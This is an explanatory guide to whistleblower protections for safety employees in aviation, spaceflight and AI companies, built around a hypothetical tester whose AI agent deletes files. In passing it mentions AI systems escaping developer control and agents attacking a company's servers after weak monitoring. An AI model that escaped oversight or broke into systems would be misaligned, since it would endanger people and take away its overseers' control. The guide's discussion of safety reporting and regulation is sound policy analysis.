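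OpenAI may be refusing to give details about the 2026 dismissals to protect privacy, prepare for a lawsuit or hide a weak case, so outsiders can't infer much from the refusal. In April 2024, it dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. That experience gives OpenAI a reason to be vague even when it has good grounds for a dismissal. Mowshowitz accepts that the 2026 dismissals could be anything from a pretext to a necessary response, but he thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion.

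Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage other employees. Korbak told Hindustan Times that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in making that claim. Still, employees who cannot tell which act led to the three dismissals may reasonably avoid everything the dismissed employees did, including what OpenAI says it encourages.

### Notes, copies and legal advice

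A lawyer would probably begin by advising Hanna to write down who said what, and when, on the day it happened, because a note made then is much more convincing than her memory a year later. If she keeps her notes only on a company laptop, she will lose them when a guard takes the laptop. Any notes she keeps at home should leave out customers' names and technical details, or they may breach her confidentiality clause. The company could also demand to see her notes in a lawsuit, so an angry guess about the launch manager's motives may later embarrass her.

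Copying company documents is riskier, and courts have considered how much was copied and why. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a General Dynamics subsidiary, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files before suing on the government's behalf. In 2011, a federal appeals court whose rulings apply in California held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement because her copying was so extensive and indiscriminate. A year earlier, New Jersey's highest court had upheld a verdict for Joyce Quinlan, a personnel executive at the aerospace supplier Curtiss-Wright. She had copied about 1,800 pages and given them to her lawyers for a discrimination case. Even so, her employer could lawfully dismiss her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's use of one in the lawsuit.

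Hanna could instead list the title, date and location of each document that matters, so that an investigator or a court can demand it. But the company could delete a file before anyone asks for it, or she could omit one whose importance she didn't see. Forwarding files to a private account solves that problem but can look like theft. Apple and OpenAI are suing each other over alleged thefts of trade secrets by employees who moved between them. OpenAI accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts and then monitoring them after they leave, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

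An employee should speak to her own lawyer before she copies anything, signs an exit agreement or hands over her phone. The company's lawyers represent the company, even when they are friendly. If investigators ask to see her private messages, she can ask for time to get advice, though an at-will employee may be fired for refusing. Once she expects an investigation, she should not delete anything and should turn off automatic message deletion, because a judge may assume that the missing messages would have hurt her case.

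Hanna doesn't need to wait for legal advice before sending her objection to the launch manager and the head of safety testing. Both are entitled to see her test results, so she would not be disclosing anything to an outsider. Legal advice also costs money, and a cautious lawyer may tell her to say nothing until long after Tuesday's release. She can send the objection from her work account on Wednesday afternoon and call a lawyer from her own phone that evening.

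## Bringing a retaliation claim in aerospace

If an aircraft manufacturer fires an engineer for reporting a safety violation, she can bring a retaliation claim under a US statute known as AIR21, named after an aviation law that Congress passed in April 2000. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates these claims. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* reproduces the statute. Bills to protect AI employees would use much of AIR21's procedure.

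### Who can claim, and for which reports

For its first two decades, AIR21 protected only employees of airlines and of companies that worked for airlines. The version printed by govinfo (2015) begins "No air carrier or contractor or subcontractor", which left manufacturers' staff arguing about whether their employer qualified. A digest of rulings by the U.S. Department of Labor describes a man who said he had lost his job for reporting flight-safety problems on an aircraft tested in Wichita, Kansas. OSHA dismissed his complaint for lack of jurisdiction because it found his employer was not an air carrier. He then had to argue before a judge that the company was an air carrier or worked for one.

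Congress removed most of this problem in December 2020, in the same law that allowed larger penalties for pressuring manufacturers' certification staff. AIR21 now covers companies that hold an FAA certificate for designing, building or operating aircraft, and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so a Boeing engineer no longer has to show a connection to an airline. But a start-up still developing its first aircraft may not have one of these certificates. Its staff may have to show that it supplies a company that does, or sue on other grounds, as Briahna O'Neill did in California after Wisk Aero dismissed her.

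The employee's report must concern an actual or alleged violation of an FAA rule or another federal law on aviation safety. She can make it to her employer or to the federal government, so an email to her manager is enough. The statute also protects someone who was about to report, if the employer knew it, and someone who testified in a safety proceeding. It does not mention reports to journalists. An employee who deliberately caused a violation without instructions from the company is not protected.

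The law covers alleged violations, so an engineer can win a retaliation claim even if she loses the technical argument. But she has to connect her concern to a rule. That is easy when a bolt is missing and much harder with software like the 737 MAX's, which may have complied with every rule.

### Hanna's claim, from complaint to appeal

Suppose Hanna tests flight-control software for an aircraft manufacturer. On March 2, 2026, she emails her manager that the software fails an FAA requirement for handling sensor failures, and asks him to hold the next delivery. On March 20, he writes to a director that she "keeps costing us deliveries". The company dismisses her on April 10, citing late test reports.

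| Step | Time limit in the statute | Hanna's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Labor Department | 90 days after the dismissal | Due by July 9; she files on June 4 |
| OSHA's findings | 60 days after the complaint | Due by August 3 |
| Objection by either side | 30 days after the findings | Due by September 2 if OSHA is on time |
| Hearing before a judge | "Expeditiously", with no fixed date | Unknown |
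| Final order | 120 days after the hearing ends | Unknown |
| Petition to a federal court of appeals | 60 days after the final order | Unknown |

The 90-day limit is the most dangerous one for Hanna. A dismissed employee may spend the first month looking for work and the second hoping the company will reconsider. If Hanna complains to the company's ethics hotline in May and waits for an answer, her time could run out by July.

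Once she files, the department must notify the company and the FAA, so the FAA learns about the faulty software even if her claim fails. The company can respond in writing and present statements from witnesses.

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated against Hanna, it orders the company to take her back. The company can object and demand a hearing, but it must reinstate her in the meantime. Without this rule, a large company could keep an engineer out of her job for years by appealing. But Hanna would return to a manager who wanted her gone, and OSHA issues very few of these orders.

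If OSHA rejects her claim, she can demand a hearing. Under OSHA's (2002) rules, an administrative law judge in the Labor Department hears the case from the beginning. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court. If OSHA orders the company to reinstate her and nobody requests a hearing within 30 days, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

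An employee who wins is reinstated with back pay, compensation for other losses, and the reasonable cost of her lawyers and expert witnesses. The statute does not provide for punitive damages. The main financial risk of losing is her own legal bill. She has to pay the company's lawyers only if her claim was frivolous or in bad faith, and then no more than $1,000.

A case can take years to reach a hearing, although the fixed time limits suggest it would last months. Michael Harding, an inspector at So. Cal Precision Aircraft, lost his job on October 10, 2007, and complained to OSHA 30 days later, according to a decision by a U.S. Department of Labor judge. The judge issued that decision in December 2011, more than four years after the complaint. Harding won because the judge found that the company had dismissed him for reporting unsafe conditions to the FAA, according to The Employment Law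 Group's *DOL Judge Rules in Favor of Aircraft Maintenance Whistleblower*.

### Proving why the company acted

Under the contributing-factor test, Hanna must first show that her report more likely than not played some part in her dismissal. She can point to her March 2 email, her manager's complaint to the director 18 days later, and her dismissal 39 days after she objected. Her case would be weaker with only the dates, because the late test reports fell in the same weeks.

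OSHA applies a simpler form of this test before it investigates. It must dismiss her complaint unless it contains enough facts to suggest a link between her report and her firing, so she should describe her manager's message in the complaint if she already knows about it.

If Hanna proves the link, the company can still win by showing with *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent the email. This standard is higher than the ordinary civil standard, which is "more likely than not", but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a percentage to it, but suppose the judge takes it to mean about 75% and thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed Hanna anyway. The company loses, although it would have won under the ordinary standard.

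Suppose Hanna handed in four of her last ten reports late. If two colleagues were late just as often and kept their jobs, the company will struggle to show that it would have dismissed Hanna for lateness alone. If it dismissed both colleagues and had given Hanna a final written warning on February 16, two weeks before her email, it will probably win, even if her manager was delighted to see her go.

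If the reports were late because she was repeating the failed sensor tests, she should say so, since the company would then be counting safety work against her.

This division of proof is fairer to employees than a manager may think, because the company knows why it dismissed Hanna and holds the personnel files, while she has to reconstruct its reasons from outside. But the contributing-factor test does not excuse poor work, and a report filed the day before an expected dismissal will not protect someone the company had already decided to let go.

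### What happened to past claims

In May 2026, the latest figures in OSHA's *Data and Statistics* were for fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. OSHA received 64 AIR21 cases that year and decided 66, including some from earlier years. The table combines the two kinds of settlement that OSHA lists separately.

| Outcome at OSHA | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2 (3%) | 13 (3%) |
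| Settled | 9 (14%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 43 (65%) | 330 (68%) |
| Withdrawn | 12 (18%) | 60 (12%) |
| Total | 66 | 484 |

An employee with a typical case therefore has about a one in five chance of getting a favourable decision or a settlement at OSHA. The chance of a favourable decision is about one in 37. Interim reinstatement is a strong legal right, but few employees can have benefited from it, because OSHA upheld only 13 claims in six years.

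These figures do not measure how many claims were sound. If 100 claims ended in the six-year proportions, 3 would be upheld, 17 settled and 80 dismissed or withdrawn. OSHA's figures would be the same whether only the 20 upheld or settled claims were sound, or another 30 were sound but failed because the employee missed a deadline, could not get the manager's messages, or ran out of money.

Settlements do not show much about a claim's merit either. A company with a weak defense has good reason to settle before OSHA rules against it, which keeps strong claims out of the "upheld" row. Companies also pay small sums to settle weak claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010) found that settlements were "generally minimal" under three other whistleblower laws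 that OSHA enforces.

The same audit gives reason to distrust some of the dismissals. About 80% of the investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. The audit shows that OSHA could reject a claim without investigating it properly, but it is old and did not examine AIR21 cases, so it cannot show how many aviation employees lost because of a poor investigation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found errors in how OSHA recorded settlements and thought the true share of favourable outcomes in 2007 might be 19%, not the official 21%.

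OSHA's table also excludes the results of later hearings. If OSHA dismisses an engineer's claim and she wins before a judge two years later, her case will still be listed as a dismissal. But even a fair investigator would dismiss many claims, because filing costs little and some people who expect to lose their jobs for good reasons will file.

The 2020 reform brought no obvious increase in claims. OSHA received 67 AIR21 cases in fiscal 2020, before the law changed, and 57, 61 and 64 in the next three years. The pandemic may have hidden an increase by reducing the number of people working in aviation. Manufacturers' employees may also be unaware that they can now file.

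### John Barnett's claim against Boeing

John Barnett worked in quality control at Boeing for many years. His retaliation case under AIR21 lasted about seven years, and no judge decided it. He said he had once seen metal shavings near flight-control wiring, where they could have cut the wires and caused a catastrophe. He also reported problems with up to a quarter of the oxygen systems on the 787. These details come from Claims Journal's *Boeing Whistleblower's Family Settles Suit With Aircraft Maker Over His Death* (2025). According to WSOC-TV, Boeing said it had reviewed and addressed his concerns several years earlier.

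Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* accused Boeing of wrongful retaliation under AIR21. According to WeMoral's *John Barnett*, he alleged that after he reported safety problems, Boeing gave him low performance scores, separated him from his team and stopped him from transferring to other divisions. He also said that senior managers treated him with contempt. Boeing disputed his claim.

According to WeMoral, OSHA took almost four years to investigate, although the statute gives it 60 days. In November 2020, OSHA found no reasonable cause to believe that Boeing had violated the law. Barnett objected, as AIR21 allows, and the case went to an administrative law judge (2021-AIR-00007). WeMoral also reports that his lawyers had obtained a trial date in June 2024. WeMoral is a secondary account, so it is weaker evidence than OSHA's own letter would be.

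Barnett died on March 9, 2024, aged 62, and the authorities later ruled his death a suicide. He had spent several days in Charleston, South Carolina, answering lawyers' questions for his case. The judge had not yet held the hearing at which Barnett could have challenged OSHA's finding.

His family then brought a separate wrongful-death lawsuit in federal court. Catchpole's *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower* reports that his mother claimed Boeing had contributed to his death. The two sides announced a settlement in a one-page notice in May 2025, before Boeing had answered the suit. The notice allowed either side to reopen the case if they did not complete the settlement within 60 days.

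A filing that September showed that Boeing had agreed to pay $50,000 for the wrongful-death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). A wider, confidential settlement also ended Barnett's own retaliation claim. The filing did not disclose whether Boeing paid anything more under that agreement, so the total may have been higher. Boeing continued to deny wrongdoing.

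The settlement doesn't show whether Barnett would have won, because a company may settle with a grieving family whatever it thinks of the claim. OSHA's finding counts against him, but the judge would have heard the evidence afresh.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says that slow Labor Department cases add to their hardship (*Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket*, 2024). The firm has a professional interest, but a person without a job or a reference suffers more from a seven-year case than a company does. OSHA's workload may partly explain the delay. Its whistleblower programme enforced 23 statutes, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021), and AIR21 accounted for only 64 of the 3,243 cases it took on in fiscal 2023.

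The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, lets employees take a retaliation claim to federal court if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days. OSHA recorded 12 claims taken to court this way in fiscal 2023. AIR21 contains no similar right, and OSHA recorded no such cases under it in six years. If AIR21 had included that right, Barnett could have gone to court years before OSHA finished its investigation.

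### Spaceflight companies and government contractors

AIR21 leaves out much of the space industry. The FAA states that the law covers only employees of US air carriers and of US aircraft and component manufacturers, along with their contractors and subcontractors. Companies need an FAA licence to launch rockets, but it is not one of the certificates that bring an employer under AIR21. The FAA directs everyone else to its hotline, which accepts safety reports about rockets but cannot get a caller reinstated.

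Some space employees have protection under other laws, depending on who pays their employer or owns its shares.

| Employer | Law | What the employee must report | Where the claim starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, aircraft manufacturer or supplier | AIR21 | A violation of aviation safety rules | Labor Department, within 90 days |
| NASA or defence contractor | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Serious misconduct on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Agency's inspector general, within three years |
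| Most other federal contractors | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | The same | Agency's inspector general, within three years |
| Listed company | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud, including fraud against shareholders | Labor Department, within 180 days |
| Private spaceflight company with no government contract and no listed shares | None of these | – | – |

The contractor laws are better for employees than AIR21 in several ways. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that an employee can later take her claim to a federal court and ask for a jury, and that no contract can waive her rights. She can disclose her concerns to a member of Congress. She doesn't have to name an aviation rule, which would help an engineer in Roger Boisjoly's position before the Challenger launch. That engineer's employer might still argue that a danger to seven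 astronauts is not a danger to the public.

An engineer at a NASA contractor who is worried about one of the company's private passenger flights has less protection, because most protected subjects have to concern a government contract. Sarbanes-Oxley would help her only if the company is listed and has misled its investors, for example about its test results. If the company charged NASA for tests it never ran, she could also rely on the False Claims Act. That law protects employees who report suspected fraud against the government to a supervisor or refuse to take part in it, according to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026). None of this helps an engineer at an unlisted company that takes tourists into space without government money. She would have to rely on state law or her employment contract.

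On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. The order does not change the whistleblower laws, but National Law Review warns that managers may be unsure how to respond when they learn that an employee has spoken to Congress. Those laws give a contractor a narrow defence if an authorized official ordered it to punish the employee and left it no choice. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could qualify.

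Congress has been trying to remove that defence. The Senate passed a first bill, S. 874, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, on April 29, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). It reached the House on May 4 and stayed at the desk there, according to FastDemocracy. The Senate passed a second version, S. 4631, on May 21 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House passed its own, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20.

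The House version would make clear that officials have no authority to request a reprisal. It would also protect employees who refuse to help break a law or regulation, according to the committee members' statement in *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). That protection would help an engineer whose manager tells her to sign a false test record. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* adds that the House left out intelligence agency contractors, one of the differences the two chambers have to settle.

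The House planned to take up an amended S. 4631 on November 30, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the House postponed the bill that day after a member objected that too few members were present. Congress had planned only three weeks of work before the end of its term, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026), and a bill that doesn't pass by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

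Until a version becomes law, an engineer at a NASA contractor who refuses to sign a false record should also report the instruction, because current law protects her disclosure more clearly than her refusal. She could send the agency's inspector general a short letter the same day with the test number and the name of the person who told her to sign.

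## Taking an AI safety concern outside the company

An employee of an AI company who reports a safety concern to the government may have strong legal protection in one state and almost none in another. The main difference is whether the law protects warnings about danger or only reports of broken rules.

Suppose the launch manager tells Hanna on Friday that he will release the agent on Tuesday, with file deletion switched on and the fault unexplained. That afternoon she learns that one of the first customers will run it on computers controlling the ventilation in several apartment buildings. If the agent deleted the ventilation settings, exhaust fumes from the underground garages could build up, and she thinks as many as 20 residents could be seriously hurt. As far as she knows, no law forbids the release. For each law, the table gives the likely result if she worked where it applies and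 warned a government official.

| Law | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies | Hanna's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Court orders, lawyers' fees | Probably not protected |
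| New York: Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Probably protected |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as New York | Supervisor or government agency | Reinstatement, back pay, further damages | Probably protected |
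| European Union: Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | Set by each country, including full compensation | Unclear |
| US bill: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor, agency or member of Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay | Probably protected if the bill passes |
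| US: Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Fraud | Supervisor, federal agency or member of Congress | Reinstatement, back pay | Not protected |

### California's 50-person threshold

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hanna tests whether an agent works properly, so her company could argue that the law doesn't protect her. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

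The harm Hanna fears, at most 20 injuries, is also too small to count as a *catastrophic risk* under SB 53. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If the same fault injured five people at each of 100 customers, the 500 injuries would probably be treated as 100 separate incidents, each below the threshold.

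Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured about 33 people, would fall below SB 53's threshold. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have had a better claim. The law concerns the harm an employee can reasonably foresee, and the two could have argued that agents outside the company's control might do much worse than break into one company's servers.

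Employees can avoid the threshold by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. If Hanna's company had promised in that framework to test every agent for loss of control and skipped the test, a covered employee could report this without estimating how many people might be hurt. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees than SB 53, but Hanna would need reasonable cause to believe the company had broken a law.

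Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and inform their officers and directors every quarter, except anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering an AI safety concern, so the required updates give its staff something the policy doesn't. But the first monthly update would come too late for a concern about a release planned for Tuesday.

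If a covered employee sues for retaliation, SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test, as AIR21 does in aviation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a fair description of what the law offers Hanna, but it is too strong for a biosecurity researcher who finds that a model can help build a weapon, since SB 53 was written for employees in that position.

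### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's general labour law protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if she can't show that anyone broke a rule. Before going to a public body, she normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem, though there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. Hanna's Wednesday note about the deletions would help her meet the notice requirement, but she should send the launch manager a second note about the ventilation, because he may not know who the customer is.

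Her original objection, that customers could lose records, would have been much weaker under this law, because losing a spreadsheet rarely endangers anyone's health. Her objection now concerns public safety because apartment buildings are involved.

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they describe New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report conduct by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. However, few engineers at the largest AI companies work in Illinois, and an employee in San Francisco usually cannot choose to be covered by another state's employment law.

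In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she can already act under the state's data-security law and the federal law against computer hacking. Neither law has much to do with ventilation, so James could read Hanna's warning and question the company but might find no law to enforce. Using the portal also would not give Hanna section 740's protection if she worked in California.

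From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, and the attorney general will be able to sue those that do not. An employee who discovers a concealed incident will then have a specific breach to report. The summary on Mondaq also advises AI companies to check that their employees have meaningful internal channels. If companies would rather hear about a fault before the attorney general does, the portal may lead them to improve those channels, which would help some employees who never use the portal.

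### Reports to the European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act in confidence and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches since August 2, 2026. Before then, people who used the tool had to rely on other laws for protection, such as those on product safety.

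The directive covers breaches of law, which could hurt Hanna's case, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include harm to public health or safety that can spread widely. A fault at one customer might not qualify. She would have a better argument if the agent could repeat the fault wherever customers sync their folders. She could also have trouble showing a breach because some of the AI Act's duties have not yet taken effect.

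If an employee in Europe is penalized after reporting a concern, the employer has to prove that it had another, justified reason. The directive also protects disclosures to the public when an authority has failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, or when the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. No US law in the table protects a disclosure to the press in this way.

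Hanna could send the AI Office a report from San Francisco if her company sells the agent in Europe. But a European country's employment law would probably not apply if the company then dismissed her in California.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect Hanna anywhere in the country. It would forbid an employer from punishing someone for reporting what she reasonably believes is a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The launch manager's refusal would be an important part of her report because the bill covers a company's response to a danger as well as the danger itself.

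She could report to a supervisor, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress. The bill does not mention journalists or outside auditors, although it protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. That wording might cover an auditor the company has hired, but it would be harder to apply to an independent evaluator such as METR. No court has had to decide whether it covers either.

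An employee would first file a claim with the Labor Department, under AIR21's procedure and burdens of proof. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. John Barnett had no such right in his claim against Boeing. An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her lawyers' fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

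The bill allows an employee to sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and AIR21's procedure gives her just 90 days to complain. The Legal 500 describes the bill as giving employees six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An employee who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her case.

Two other phrases in the bill could cause disputes. Its definition of an artificial system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so a company might argue that the law doesn't cover an agent sold inside office software. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations of law, and Hanna doesn't suspect any, so her company could claim that describing the agent's design was unlawful. She could reduce that risk by reporting the deletions and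 the customer's name without describing how the agent works.

### Whether danger alone should be enough

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill's standard because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They write that under current law, it is unclear whether an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and told a government body about it would have had any protection. Federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not taken it to mean a catastrophe.

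Courts have not protected every safety concern either. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the case of Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who had told a newspaper that too few officers were on patrol. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Hanna's case would be strong on the last two, since the release is on Tuesday and fumes can kill. It would be weaker on likelihood, because all 3 deletions happened in folders synced to a cloud drive, and she does not know whether the buildings' computers sync theirs. She should find out before she writes to anyone, or say in her report that she could not.

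People could reasonably object to such a broad standard. The bill would apply to any business that pays someone to work for it, including a hospital or bank that uses AI. Senator Rand Paul raised a similar problem in September 2026 when he blocked a different bill that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software for analysing prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

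Confidentiality is another difficulty. An employee whose concern was sincere and reasonable but wrong could give valuable secrets to any of the 535 members of Congress, and the company could not punish her for it. AI companies also employ many people who think the whole industry is dangerous. If 10 members of a 20-person safety team had reported to Congress and the company then had to halve the team, any of those 10 who lost their jobs could sue, and the company would have to justify each of those layoffs with clear and convincing evidence.

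These objections are better arguments for limiting who is covered and who may receive secrets than for a threshold like California's. Congress could apply the danger standard only to companies that develop advanced models, and name an office with secure systems to receive technical details. A casualty threshold would solve neither problem for the largest risks. It would also make an employee's protection depend on a number she usually cannot know. Hanna's estimate of 20 injuries, for example, depends on the wind, the time of day and how many residents are at home.

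### Where the federal bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The bill had still not passed by late September 2026, when Grassley tried to get it through by *unanimous consent*. This procedure saves weeks of debate, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains. The bill was still pending in November.

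Other AI bills also failed to get unanimous consent that autumn. Paul blocked the kill-switch bill on September 16, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection had blocked another AI safety bill by October 1. Because one objection is enough to block unanimous consent, these failures are weak evidence of how many senators would vote for the bills.

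The protections could also pass as part of the annual defence bill. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to it. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. In late November the two chambers were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The protections will become law this year only if the negotiators include them or if both chambers pass Grassley's bill separately. Otherwise, supporters will have to start again in the Congress that meets in January.

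Under the FRONTIER Act, employees could for the first time warn a federal official with the power to stop a dangerous model. The bill grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create a senior post for AI security in the Commerce Department and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The fault in Hanna's case would probably again be too small to count as such a risk.

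The July version could also have reduced employees' rights. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's rules on whistleblowers, employees would have needed equivalent federal rules to keep the same rights. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by December 1. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so her version may have a better chance next year than the original has now.

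### Choosing who to tell

None of these officials is likely to stop Hanna's release by Tuesday, because anyone who opens her email on Monday morning would still have to check whether she is right.

A state attorney general is probably the best choice for an employee who believes her company has broken a law. Attorneys general can demand documents and sue, and California's is one of the recipients SB 53 names. They are less useful when the company has done something dangerous but legal.

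Congress can look into any danger, even one no law covers. But members cannot order a company to change a product, and because they answer to voters, they may want publicity more than Hanna does. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly with help from contacts in industry and government, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus's staff may understand her test results sooner than her own representative's office would. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

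An outside auditor may understand the fault better than any of these officials. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. A California law that Newsom signed in September 2026 sets rules for how auditors evaluate AI products. Hanna would still need to ask how an auditor handles confidential messages, because the evaluators working with OpenAI may have to tell the company that she contacted them.

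The press can act before Tuesday, and a customer who reads that the agent might switch off a building's ventilation will probably cancel without waiting for a court. But Hanna would have almost no legal protection if she went to the press, while government employees have more. In 2003, the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights. The government fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that federal whistleblower law could protect his disclosure. The AI bill has the same danger standard as that law but doesn't include its protection for going to the press.

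She could also ask the company to warn the customer, or to keep the agent off the ventilation computers for now. That is a smaller request than postponing the whole release, and a manager who refused it would find it hard to explain why to an attorney general later.

### What Jacob Coxon's resignation changed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

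Washington responded more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The response included legislators who seldom took part in AI debates, and several Republicans joined the Democrats who led the calls for new rules. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, though he may already have been working on it. The heads of several rival companies agreed with him.

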